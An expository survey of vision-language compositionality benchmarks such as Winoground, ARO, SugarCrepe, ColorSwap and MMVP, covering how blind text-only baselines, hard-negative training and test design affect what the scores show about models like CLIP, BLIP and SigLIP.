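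The choice of items matters more for BLIP2. Its 19.0 on the full test is within the range that a guesser might get, but its 26.7 on the 172 untagged items is clearly above the 11.1 to 22.2 that a guesser would usually get there. BLIP2 also does as well on these items as on the non-compositional ones, as one would expect if it had learned some composition, though with only 30 non-compositional items the comparison is noisy.

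Herzig and colleagues also trained BLIP further on scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations. The training included wrong captions that reversed a relation, such as "a cat chasing a dog" for a picture of a dog chasing a cat. BLIP's group score on the untagged items rose from 19.2 to 25.6, mostly because its image score rose from 23.8 to 34.3. CLIP's group score barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.7. When they trained BLIP on random scene graphs instead, its group score on the full test fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.0. So training on relations did raise BLIP's score on the untagged items, as it should if they test composition.

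Salazar and colleagues argue that long captions teach composition, and cite LSS's Winoground result as part of the evidence, but that result doesn't support their claim. Their headline Winoground figures, 17.5 for LSS and 17.2 for CLIP, are averages of the text, image and group scores, and both are below the 22.2 expected from guessing. LSS's text score is two points higher than CLIP's, but its group score is lower on both the full test and the untagged items. Their better evidence comes from SugarCrepe++, where LSS beat CLIP by 8.5 points.

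DreamLIP has the best score of the CLIP relatives on the untagged items, at 13.4, and it scored 10.5 on the visually difficult items, where CLIP scored 0. It also has a finer-grained image network than CLIP, so the long captions may not be the reason for its higher scores.

### Trimming the 171

The closest thing to a later review of the items is *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2025). Its method cuts a photograph into overlapping crops and a caption into phrases such as "black cat", matches each phrase to its best crop, and averages the results. On the 171 untagged items, this raised SigLIP 2's group score from 11.7 to 17.0 and lowered CLIP's from 9.4 to 8.8.

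They found that many captions in the 171 items, such as "a snake eats a bird", were too short to break into phrases, so they kept the 102 items whose captions they could split meaningfully. On those, the method raised SigLIP 2's group score by 13.7 points to 21.6, and its largest version's by 11.8 points to 20.6.

They chose the 102 items to suit their method, so this did not test whether the labels are right. Guessing could also score up to about 24 on 102 items, so even the improved scores are not clearly above chance.

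The published figures imply that the unmodified SigLIP 2 passed 12 of the 69 dropped items but only 8 of the 102 that were kept, and that the largest version passed 17 and 9. Both models found the short, simple captions easier. Thrush and colleagues had found the same with CLIP, whose group score fell as captions got longer. So even among the items that Diwan and colleagues considered clean, a model's score depends a good deal on how much there is in the caption to compose.

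## Can a model pass a composition test without composing?

A model can pass a composition test without composing if the test shows it one image and asks it to pick the true caption from several. The wrong captions are usually altered versions of the true one, and the alterations tend to produce odd English. A language model that never receives the image can then do well by picking the most natural sentence. On one widely used test, this method picks the true caption 98.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Winoground's design prevents this, but the designs of several later tests do not.

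### ARO and NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a test called ARO (attribution, relation and order) to support their claim that vision-language models behave like bags of words. It has 58,685 items, according to *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 17 such tests. Each item has a photograph, a true caption and one or more altered captions that a program produced.

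The relation part swaps two objects, so that "the bus is to the right of the trees" becomes "the trees is to the right of the bus". The attribution part swaps two descriptions, turning "the striped zebra and the large tree" into "the large zebra and the striped tree". The two order parts take captions from COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of photographs with human-written captions, and rearrange the words in four ways. A model gets an item right if it scores the true caption highest. CLIP got 59.0% of the relation items and 62.0% of the attribution items right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

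Yuksekgonul and colleagues then trained CLIP further on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. The new training added altered versions of the true captions to each batch, so the model could no longer succeed just by recognising the subject, as CLIP usually could in its original training. The resulting model, NegCLIP, gained between 9 and 40 points on the four parts of ARO:

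| Part of ARO | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | OPT (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50 | 59.0 | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| Attribution | 50 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| Order, COCO | 20 | 46.0 | 86.0 | 97.9 |
| Order, Flickr30K | 20 | 60.0 | 91.0 | 98.6 |

The last column is a blind baseline, the language model OPT, which gets no image input. In their work on language priors, Lin and colleagues had OPT pick the caption to which it assigned the highest probability. It beat NegCLIP on all four parts.

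A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. In "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water", several words almost never follow the ones before them, so the sentence gets a tiny probability. The swapped captions are less obviously wrong, but they often describe unlikely scenes, and some contain grammatical errors such as "the trees is".

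This flaw undermines high scores on ARO much more than low ones. NegCLIP may have learned who is doing what to whom or just to prefer ordinary English, and we can't tell which from its ARO scores. CLIP's low scores are still evidence that it composes poorly, because it did badly even though there was an easy way to do well.

### Correcting for likely captions

Generative models have a built-in preference for ordinary English, because they learn to predict text. Lin and colleagues worked out when this preference helps and when it should be removed. They score a caption by the probability that the model would generate it for the image, P(text | image), and adjust that score for how probable the caption is without any image:

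score = P(text | image) / P(text)^α

The adjustment follows from Bayes' rule:

1. In a given test, the probability that a caption is right for an image is proportional to P(image | text) × P_test(text), where P_test(text) is how often that caption is the true one in the test.
2. Lin and colleagues assume that P(image | text) is the same in the test as in the training data. A white duck looks the same in both.
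3. The model's own P(text | image) is proportional to P(image | text) × P(text). Dividing by P(text) and multiplying by P_test(text) therefore gives the best score for the test.
4. If P_test(text) is proportional to P(text)^(1−α), the result is the formula above.

With α = 0 the score is P(text | image). This suits a test whose true captions are as ordinary as those in the training data, as is nearly the case in ARO, because an improbable caption is then probably false. Setting α = 1 entirely removes the preference for likely captions, which suits a test where an unusual caption is as likely to be true as a common one. Winoground meets that condition by design, since each caption in a pair is right for exactly one of the pair's two photographs.

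Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen. A model might give "people are posing in a kitchen" a probability of 0.010 and "people are cooking in a kitchen" 0.012, because people in kitchens usually cook. If the probabilities without the image are 0.002 and 0.006, then with α = 1 the scores become 5 and 2, and the true caption wins. (Real caption probabilities are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

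P(text) can be estimated by averaging P(text | image) over many images. Lin and colleagues found that a few images of random noise work as well as a thousand training images. This also gives a second kind of blind baseline, in which a vision-language model scores captions while looking at noise. They tried all three scores on BLIP, using its text generator instead of its matching head:

| Test | Chance | BLIP shown noise | α = 0 | α = 1 |
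|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation | 50 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 68.1 |
| ARO, attribution | 50 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| ARO, order, COCO | 20 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 32.4 |
| ARO, order, Flickr30K | 20 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 |
| Winoground, text score | 25 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.0 |

The zero for Winoground was derived from the scoring rule, not measured. On the order items, showing BLIP the real photograph instead of noise adds less than one point. Correcting for its preference for likely captions lowers its score by 55 to 67 points, so nearly all of its apparent skill on these items came from the text. On the attribution items, by contrast, the photograph adds nearly 15 points, and most of the accuracy remains after the same correction.

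On Winoground, the correction raised BLIP's text score from 27.0 to 33.0, which moved it above the range that guessing produces. The best value of α was 0.84, close to the 1 that the theory suggests, and gave a score of 36.5. The same correction raised LLaVA-1.5's text score by eight points and its group score from 24.8 to 27.5.

### Why a second image defeats a blind model

A model that ignores the image gets zero on Winoground's text, image and group scores, however good its English, because its score s(C, I) depends only on the caption C. To pass the text score, it would have to score C₀ above C₁ for one photograph and C₁ above C₀ for the other, which is impossible if its caption scores never change. To pass the image score, it would have to score the same caption higher with one photograph than with the other, but it gives both the same score.

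On a test with one image per question, a model benefits from preferring the likelier caption if the true caption tends to be likelier. With two images per question, each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so the same preference can only lower the group score. Udandarao and colleagues recommend group scoring for this reason. They also recommend using several wrong captions per image and drawing the true and false captions from the same source.

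### SugarCrepe's repair

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tried to repair the one-image format instead. They first measured how well two text-only models did on existing tests. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On 9 of the 10 tasks, these models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP without seeing the images. The wrong captions included "Olives and grape inside a plate" and "Books the looking at people are."

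They built a replacement from COCO photographs and captions in three stages:

1. ChatGPT rewrote each true caption into a false one, with instructions to keep it sensible and grammatical.
2. People compared the new captions with the photographs and removed any that happened to be true.
3. An algorithm discarded items until the two blind models were no better than guessing.

The third stage balances the test items by plausibility and grammar. For each item, the algorithm computes how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption is than the false one, then uses the two differences to place the item on a grid. Each cell is paired with the one on the opposite side of the origin, where the differences are the same size but favor the opposite caption. The algorithm removes items at random from the fuller cell of each pair until both have the same number. Any rule that uses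 only these two scores is then right as often as it is wrong, apart from small differences within a cell. Vera and the grammar model both score about 50% on the finished test, which has 7,512 items.

Hsieh and colleagues used the repaired test to check how much training on hard negatives had really taught. For a fair comparison, they produced wrong captions by the old rules for COCO captions as well, and gave models two captions to choose from in both cases. The table compares CLIP after ordinary further training on COCO with a version that also trained on swapped captions:

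| Wrong captions | Ordinary training | Training on swaps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, swapped words | 68.8 | 94.5 | 25.7 |
| Old rules, shuffled words | 63.0 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 70.8 | 76.2 | 5.4 |
| SugarCrepe, one word or phrase replaced | 84.8 | 85.5 | 0.8 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 85.6 | 86.6 | 1.0 |

Most of the gain from training on hard negatives disappeared when the wrong captions were sensible English. This is better evidence than the blind baselines that the training taught a shortcut, because it tests the trained models themselves. People scored 99.5% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Ordinary training on COCO had already raised CLIP from 63.3% to 70.8% on those items, a larger gain than the hard negatives added.

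### The biases that remained

SugarCrepe is balanced against two blind models, but other blind models can still find differences between its true and false captions. BLIP shown only noise got 77.1% of the swapped items right, slightly more than the 76.2% that Lin and colleagues list for NegCLIP with the photographs. Setting α to 1, which removes the preference for likely captions, lowered BLIP's score on the swapped items from 91.0 to 85.5 and also lowered its other two scores, although Lin and colleagues had expected it to help on SugarCrepe. The true captions must still be likelier on average, at least by BLIP's estimate. An intermediate α, tuned to the test, gave the best results.

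Udandarao and colleagues tested SugarCrepe with stronger blind models. They used LLaMA2-13B, an ordinary language model, and caption writers that they trained themselves and gave only the text at test time. The last column below is for a caption writer that had further training on COCO.

| Kind of wrong caption in SugarCrepe | CLIP | LLaMA2-13B, blind | Caption writer, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
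| Object added | 77.2 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

The added items have an especially simple flaw, which is that the false caption is longer than the true one. Each extra word multiplies a caption's probability by a number below 1, so the true caption usually has the higher probability. When the researchers divided the log-probability by the caption's length, LLaMA's accuracy on added objects fell from 92.0% to 16.3%.

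CLIP beat the blind captioning model only on items where the false caption replaced an object or an attribute. Those items mostly test whether a model can recognise what is in the picture. On the swapped items, which are the closest to Winoground, the blind model was 13 to 14 points ahead.

Filtering with more models might not help much. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used to balance SugarCrepe gets 52.7% on it in the replication by Udandarao and colleagues, but two other models from the same software package get 67.8% and 68.5%. The scoring method matters too. The language model Flan-T5-XL averaged 50.0% when Lin and colleagues tested it and 79.5% when Udandarao and colleagues did.

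A model can score in the low eighties without any image, so a score in that range cannot establish that a model composes, although this does not prove that CLIP or any other model used these shortcuts. For example, CLoVe, another version of CLIP with hard-negative training, has both the highest SugarCrepe score (84.9) and the lowest Winoground group score (4.8) of the 22 dual encoders that *CompoSET* compares.

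### Changing one thing in the picture

Laure Delisle and Pietro Perona built CompoSET in response to a different weakness, which also affects tests with two images. Winoground's annotators looked for a photograph to fit each caption, so the two photographs in an item often show unrelated scenes, and about 97% of their pixels differ. A model might match the captions to the photographs using some overall difference between the scenes rather than the relation the captions describe.

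In CompoSET, the second image is an edited copy of the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote descriptions of 80 scenes, and a Google image model drew each scene and then redrew it about 29 times, making a single change each time, such as turning a red metal tin blue. Each edit changes 8% of the pixels on average. One researcher inspected every edited image and discarded 22.4%, usually because something else had changed. This left 1,776 items, about 22 per scene. Each item has captions in three lengths and is scored by Winoground's rules.

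The best of the 22 dual encoders, the largest SigLIP-2 model, had a group score of 13.9, below the chance level of 16.67. The same model got 49.5 on BiVLC, 39.7 on ColorSwap and 31.1 on MMVP-VLM. Delisle and Perona conclude that recent progress in dual encoders is likely an artefact of how researchers designed the tests.

CompoSET adds evidence for a narrower claim, that success on tests such as BiVLC does not carry over to small changes within a crowded scene. Models have made progress on CompoSET too, from 4.4 for CLIP ViT-B/32 to 13.9. Winoground had never shown these models to be good at composition either, since all 22 also score below its chance level.

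Composition is also only part of what CompoSET tests. Only 350 of the 1,776 items swap something between two objects. The others change one property of one thing, which a model can often detect without working out how objects are related. The average hides large differences between these kinds of edit:

| Edit | Items | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Largest SigLIP-2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object's colour changes | 206 | 20.4 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
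| Two objects swap colours | 104 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
| One object's material changes | 161 | 1.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Two objects swap materials | 101 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Someone's action changes | 101 | 7.9 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| One object moves | 99 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The gap between the colour rows is the best evidence about composition in CompoSET. Both rows use the same scenes and test colour, but the models do far worse when both captions mention both colours and differ only in which object has which colour. DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions, is the only exception among the 22 models, and even its score of 18.6 is compatible with guessing.

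Delisle and Perona go further than the very low swap scores justify when they infer that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. They say that a bag-of-words model would score at chance on swaps, but under group scoring a preference for one image or caption would bring its score close to zero, about where most of these models are.

One of CompoSET's results supports that explanation. All 22 encoders had a higher image score than text score, whereas all 19 configurations tested on Winoground in 2022 had the reverse. CLIP's vectors for the two images in a CompoSET item have an average cosine similarity of 0.986. Image vectors that similar should hurt the text score most, for the same reason suggested earlier to explain the drop in text scores on Winoground's series items.

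CompoSET is weaker evidence against NegCLIP than Delisle and Perona suggest. NegCLIP scores 7.0, a small but probably real gain of 2.6 points over the 4.4 of CLIP ViT-B/32, the model it started from. Delisle and Perona say that hard negatives in the text do not transfer to edited images because NegCLIP scores below a CLIP model that gets 7.8, but that model has a finer-grained image network and different training data.

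### Colours and positions drawn to order

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) keeps the format of one image and several captions but removes the main source of bias in the text. A program picks objects and assigns colours or positions to them, an image model draws the scene, and other models check that the picture is right. The program makes the false captions by rearranging the parts of the true one, so they all have the same grammar and length. The collection has 175,221 pictures, some on a white background and some in realistic scenes.

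Gemma 3, a language model tested without the images, chose the correct one of two captions 51.2% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. That is reassuring, but it is the result of only one blind model, as Vera's was for SugarCrepe. The pictures also passed through a filter, and the image model drew "over" successfully more often than "under", so usual arrangements may be overrepresented among the true captions for positions. Sbrolli and colleagues do not report the blind results for colours and positions separately.

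In the swap version of the test, the false captions exchange the colours or the objects. The table gives results for objects on a white background:

| Swap test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Largest SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, two objects | 50.0 | 57.3 | 74.0 |
| Colours, three objects | 16.7 | 13.9 | 18.8 |
| Positions, two objects | 50.0 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Positions, three objects | 16.7 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

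SigLIP-2's score of 74.0 is good evidence that a dual encoder can connect colours to objects to some extent, since a blind preference should not help here. The ability almost disappears with a third object. NegCLIP gained about four points over its starting model with two colours and six with two positions, far less than the 22 points it gained on ARO's relation items.

Sbrolli and colleagues compared the same combinations of objects in both settings. Realistic scenes slightly lowered the colour scores but raised the position scores, by 13.8 points for the largest SigLIP-2 with two objects. The researchers suggest that a full scene gives clues about where things are. Alternatively, realistic scenes may tend to show objects in their usual arrangements, which would make the true caption easier to guess.

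Sbrolli and colleagues also offer a harder version, the confusion test, whose false captions cover every other combination of the same objects and colours, with repeats allowed. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere then comes with 15 false captions, including "a red cube and a red sphere". The swapped caption is one of the 15, so a model's raw score can never be higher than on the swap test. Chance is also lower, at 6.25% instead of 50%. The paper reports that models do worse on the confusion test and takes this as a sign of a deeper flaw than bag-of-words behaviour. But corrected for chance, the largest SigLIP-2 scores higher on the confusion test (51.3) than on the two-colour swap test (48.0), and so does CLIP ViT-B/16 (30.9 against 14.6).

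With three objects, generative models do worse on the confusion test than on the swap test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.8% on the three-colour swap test and 31.6% on the confusion test, while people scored about 96% on both. Because the options in the confusion test include repeated colours, a model must check every object to choose the best caption. It can't check only one or two and work out the rest by elimination.

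## What did ColorSwap show about learning word order?

ColorSwap showed that a vision-language model can learn one kind of word order from a little training without getting better at other kinds. Training CLIP on 1,400 image-caption pairs with swapped colours raised its group score on new colour swaps from 11.67 to 63.00, but its Winoground score fell from 9.00 to 6.25. Several generative models now score around 90 on ColorSwap, but most dual encoders still score below 40.

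### Why only colours

Burapacheep and colleagues wanted to know whether existing kinds of model can learn word order from a modest amount of data. Winoground was unsuitable for testing this because it is small and has no training set. NegCLIP was trained with swapped captions but no images to match them, whereas ColorSwap includes an image for both the original and the swapped caption.

ColorSwap keeps Winoground's format but swaps only the colour words, so "someone holding a yellow umbrella wearing a white dress" becomes "someone holding a white umbrella wearing a yellow dress". Its team included Tristan Thrush, first author of the Winoground paper. They chose colours partly because image generators often put colours on the wrong objects, which matters to people who use them. They also chose them because people's judgements about colours are clear, so a wrong answer is hard to blame on an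 ambiguous item.

A colour word usually sits right next to its noun, which makes the task easier. ColorSwap leaves out harder cases such as "The key to the shed is blue", which contains the words "the shed is blue" even though the key is blue. DALL·E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, sometimes gets that sentence wrong.

### How the examples were made

Four annotators, each with at least two years' experience in language processing, built 1,000 examples containing 2,000 image-caption pairs. The captions came from three sources:

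- The annotators wrote captions for 206 pairs by hand.
- A program filled templates with objects and colours for 1,176 pairs.
- GPT-4 and Claude 2 wrote captions for 618 pairs after seeing examples.

Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 generated nearly all the images, and Midjourney generated 39. Because these models often mix up colours, the researchers generated several images for each caption (eight with Stable Diffusion). An annotator then picked the image that fitted best, or discarded the set if none fitted. The annotator could also pick an image generated from the other caption in the example, since a model prompted for a purple vase and green grapes may produce a green vase and purple grapes.

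The annotators also rewrote the template captions while looking at both images, to make them sound natural and mention things the two images shared. The researchers then split the examples at random into 700 for training and 300 for testing. Training and test examples therefore share the same generators and caption sources, which makes the test easier for a model trained on the training set.

### Scores in 2024

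The table gives the first results, with 95% confidence intervals for the group score. Chance on the group score is 16.67 for the dual encoders and matching heads and 6.25 for the forced-choice models.

| Model | Scoring method | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | dual encoder | 35.67 | 14.67 | 11.67 (8.67–16.00) |
| FLAVA | dual encoder | 35.33 | 25.00 | 15.67 (11.67–20.00) |
| SigLIP | dual encoder | 61.67 | 37.00 | 30.33 (25.33–35.67) |
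| BLIP | dual encoder | 75.67 | 56.00 | 51.00 (45.33–56.67) |
| FLAVA | matching head | 36.33 | 18.67 | 10.33 (7.67–14.67) |
| BLIP | matching head | 94.67 | 89.00 | 87.33 (83.00–90.67) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | forced choice | 69.67 | 54.33 | 42.00 (36.33–47.33) |
| GPT-4V | forced choice | 91.33 | 76.33 | 72.00 (66.67–77.00) |

GPT-4V was nearly as good as BLIP's matching head at choosing captions, but 13 points worse at choosing images. To choose an image, GPT-4V had to compare two images in one question, whereas BLIP scored each image separately. LLaVA-1.5's interface did not accept two images, so the researchers joined them side by side. Some of the generative models' errors may therefore come from handling two images at once.

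The most informative comparison is between BLIP's two scores, because they come from the same model and test items. The matching head scored 36 points higher than the dual-encoder method. Both methods use the same image network, so that network must encode a good deal about which object has which colour. Much of this information seems to get lost when BLIP compares the image and caption using only one vector for each.

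A matching head is not enough, though. FLAVA's matching head scored no better than its dual encoder, and both scores were near or below chance. BLIP's head helped much less on Winoground than on ColorSwap, raising the Winoground group score from 12.75 to 20.25. Processing the image and caption together therefore seems to help most when the relation is as simple as that between a colour and its object.

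*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) had similar results when it compared CLIP, ViLT (which processes image and text together) and a classifier made from an image generator. ViLT did best at matching attributes to two objects, even when the test mixed familiar combinations with new ones, but the study concluded that the models' compositional understanding was clearly limited.

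### Training on colour swaps

Burapacheep and colleagues then trained CLIP and BLIP for 100 passes through the 700 training examples and tested them on both ColorSwap and Winoground.

| Model | ColorSwap group | Winoground text | Winoground image | Winoground group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.67 → 63.00 | 31.25 → 23.00 | 11.25 → 9.75 | 9.00 → 6.25 |
| BLIP, dual encoder | 51.00 → 79.67 | 37.75 → 33.25 | 15.75 → 17.50 | 12.75 → 13.25 |
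| BLIP, matching head | 87.33 → 95.33 | 48.50 → 46.25 | 24.50 → 26.75 | 20.25 → 26.75 |

CLIP's text score doubled, from 35.67 to 72.00, which shows that a dual encoder can learn to use word order at least to some extent. Its group score rose to 63.00, and more than half of that gain must have come from choosing captions better. Mean-erasure, which Anudeep and Poddar use to correct CLIP's preference for one image over the other, could not have raised the group score above the original text score of 35.67.

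The new skill did not carry over to Winoground. CLIP's text score there fell by 33 items, from clearly above chance to a level that guessing would produce. Burapacheep and colleagues report no major difference on Winoground, which understates the drop in CLIP's text score. Training for 100 passes on a small, narrow dataset may have overwritten some of what CLIP had already learned. They did not report how well the trained model did at ordinary image search, which would have helped to check this.

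BLIP's matching head is the only model component whose training may have transferred to Winoground, where its group score rose by 26 items. But its group score after training is identical to its image score, which is possible only if every item that passed the image test also passed the text test. Before training, 17 of the 98 items that passed the image test failed the text test, so the new group score may be a copying error.

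### Is the rest a matter of data and scale?

Burapacheep and colleagues argue that these models can in practice learn word order in the simple case, so their difficulty with Winoground may be "a matter of pretraining data or scale". But the training may have taught the models only to attach a colour to the noun beside it. The Winoground results fit this narrower account of what the 1,400 pairs taught better, though they don't show whether a model with much more training data would also learn the other kinds of swap.

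The scores that Anudeep and Poddar report for dual encoders in 2026 allow a rough check. They include two versions of CLIP with the same architecture, one trained by OpenAI and one by LAION on different data:

| Model | ColorSwap text | ColorSwap group | Winoground text | Winoground group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 32.7 | 7.3 | 28.25 | 7.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 35.7 | 12.0 | 31.00 | 9.00 |
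| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 56.3 | 23.3 | 35.00 | 8.25 |
| SigLIP-base | 61.3 | 30.3 | 33.00 | 10.25 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.3 | 37.0 | 37.25 | 12.25 |

LAION's version of CLIP beat OpenAI's by about 21 points on the ColorSwap text score but by only four on Winoground's. Different training data can evidently teach a dual encoder a lot about colours without teaching it much of what Winoground tests. Scale didn't reliably help either, since OpenAI's larger CLIP did slightly worse than its smaller one on both tests. More data or a bigger network of the usual kind therefore seems unlikely to give dual encoders what they lack.

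Training on hard negatives has not solved the problem. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compared CLIP with 18 variants, most of them trained further to improve composition. On ColorSwap, the models chose between two captions for each image, so guessing gives 50%. CLIP chose correctly for 60.7% of images and the variants for between 54.3% and 62.0%, with only one variant beating CLIP. NegCLIP scored 55.3%, although in the same study it scored 82.4% on ARO, compared with 48.5% for CLIP. Variants trained on larger datasets did no better on ColorSwap than those trained on COCO.

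ColorSwap's small training set may have worked so much better than NegCLIP's because it included an image for each swapped caption, which NegCLIP's did not. However, the comparison is not clean, because CLIP scored 63.00 after training and testing on examples made in the same way, while NegCLIP trained on ordinary photographs.

The pattern on Winoground is similar. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared, only its own, CLIC, improved on the original CLIP. The improvement is small in the *Half-Truths* comparison, where the better CLIC model had a text score of 32.2 against CLIP's 29.8, a difference of about ten items.

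The kind of training also seems to matter. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) trained three generative models on puzzles in which a model decides which of two sets of images a new image belongs with. One group of puzzles was mostly about objects, scenes and simple actions, and the other was about how people interact with objects. It then tested the models on Winoground without further training. Pixtral's text score was 28.75 before the puzzle training. Its best score was 33.25 after training on the first group and 54.75 after training on the second.

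That is much better transfer than CLIP got from colour swaps, and it came from training on relations. But the evidence comes mainly from Pixtral. Phi's text score was higher after ordinary training on the first kind of puzzle (24.00) than on the second (18.25), and none of the three models had an image score above 25%.

Training on colour swaps may also have partly exposed information CLIP already had. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that a simple learned adjustment to CLIP's vectors, with the model frozen, recovers information about which attribute belongs to which object. The adjusted model, LABCLIP, scored only 57.7% on ColorSwap in the *Half-Truths* comparison, so the adjustment does not carry over to every colour test.

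### Generated images and a public test set

All of ColorSwap's images come from image generators, so models might do badly because the images look unlike the ones they were trained on. Burapacheep and colleagues tested this by replacing the colour-swapped pair in each example with a random pair from the dataset. CLIP's group score rose to 99.67 and BLIP's to 100, so the models can recognise what the images show.

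This is good evidence that CLIP's failure has to do with the swap. It is weaker evidence about colours, because two random examples usually show different objects and a model can tell them apart without looking at colour. FLAVA's matching head got only 81.00 on the easy version, so some of its errors probably have another cause. The captions may also differ from those the models trained on.

These doubts affect low scores more than high ones. A high score shows that a model can tell colour-swapped images apart in this setting, if it has not trained on the answers. Whether it has is getting harder to check, because anyone can download both the training and test examples. Contamination could raise scores a lot, since training on 700 examples was enough to multiply CLIP's score by five.

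### Does the test still separate models?

ColorSwap still separates most dual encoders from good generative models, but it is no longer much help in telling which generative model is best. In *COCO-Tree*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) tested open generative models with VQAScore, which Zhu and colleagues also used for GPT-4.1 and SmolVLM-256M.

| Model | ColorSwap group score | Source |
|---|---|---|
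| SmolVLM-256M | 30.00 | Zhu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.00 | Sinha and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | 83.33 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Qwen-7B | 87.33 | Sinha and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 88.33 | Sinha and colleagues |
| InternVL-8B | 88.67 | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.08 | Zhu and colleagues |

LLaVA-1.5-13B is the same model that scored 42.00 in 2024, when it had to choose an answer. Corrected for chance, its score rises from 38.1 to 86.0. Much of the original gap between LLaVA and BLIP's matching head therefore came from how the researchers asked the question. The text score, which never involved joined images, also rose from 69.67 to 91.33.

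Sinha and colleagues also tried to improve the scores by having a language model expand each caption into a tree of simpler visual claims for the vision-language model to check. Their best group score was 92.67. Some of their figures may be unreliable, because different models have identical text, image and group scores. For example, Qwen-7B and the larger LLaVA-1.6 both have 92.00, 90.67 and 87.33, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

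GPT-4.1 fails only about 27 of the 300 test examples and beats BLIP's 2024 matching-head score by about 11 examples, which could be luck. Since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, ColorSwap probably cannot distinguish the strongest current models. Winoground scores have more room to improve. InternVL-8B got 88.67 on ColorSwap but 51.25 on Winoground with the same scoring method, so a high score on colour swaps does not guarantee a high score on Winoground's wider range of swaps.

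## What does MMVP measure, and why do models do badly on it?

MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) mainly measures whether a model can detect visual details, such as which way a dog is facing. Only about a tenth of it tests how objects are placed relative to each other. Early models did badly partly because the test consists of image pairs that CLIP confuses, and many of those models used CLIP to process images. GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right in 2023, and GPT-5 later got 77.3%.

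### Building a test from CLIP's mistakes

Shengbang Tong and colleagues built MMVP for *Eyes Wide Shut?* by searching for pictures that CLIP cannot distinguish. They compared two embeddings (vectors) of each picture, one from CLIP and one from DINOv2, a network trained on images alone that tends to keep more visual detail.

MMVP is built from pairs of images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. If two images look clearly different but CLIP gives them almost the same vector, CLIP has probably encoded at least one of them badly. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and LAION-Aesthetics, a large set collected from the web.

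The researchers then looked in each pair for a visual difference that CLIP had missed and wrote a question about it with two possible answers. One example is "Are the butterfly's wings closer to being open or closed?" The test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model sees one image at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing gives 25%.

The two images in a pair come with the same question but have opposite correct answers, so a model that ignores the image gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Park, Jung and Kang (2026) got almost exactly this result in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* when they blocked the usual routes by which image information reaches a model's answer, leaving only a chain of hidden states. One model, LVR-7B, then got 50.0% of the questions right but only one pair out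 of 150.

lmms-lab-eval, a group that publishes a corrected copy of the dataset, found two pairs with swapped answers in MMVP's original answer key. One asks whether an elephant's tusks are long or short, and the other whether an elderly person is standing or sitting. Under the original key, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked right on 98.7% of the pairs.

### Nine patterns and a version for CLIP

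Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options and asked it what general patterns the image network handled poorly. This produced the nine patterns in the table below.

CLIP cannot answer questions, so the researchers also made MMVP-VLM, in which a model matches two images to two short descriptions, such as "animal inside the basket" and "animal outside the basket". They simplified a subset of the MMVP questions and added a few more, giving 15 pairs for each pattern and 135 in total.

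The table gives the average pair accuracy for each pattern, where chance is 25%. The CLIP column covers the ten models that Tong and colleagues tested on MMVP-VLM. The last column covers eleven generative models that Basappa, Goel and colleagues (*AMVICC*, 2026) tested on the original MMVP after sorting its pairs into the same patterns.

| Pattern | What the questions ask about | CLIP-type models, MMVP-VLM | Generative models, MMVP |
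|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way something faces or moves | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether something is in the picture | 19.3 | 80.3 |
| State and condition | For example, whether the ground is wet | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| Quantity and count | How many there are | 22.7 | 56.1 |
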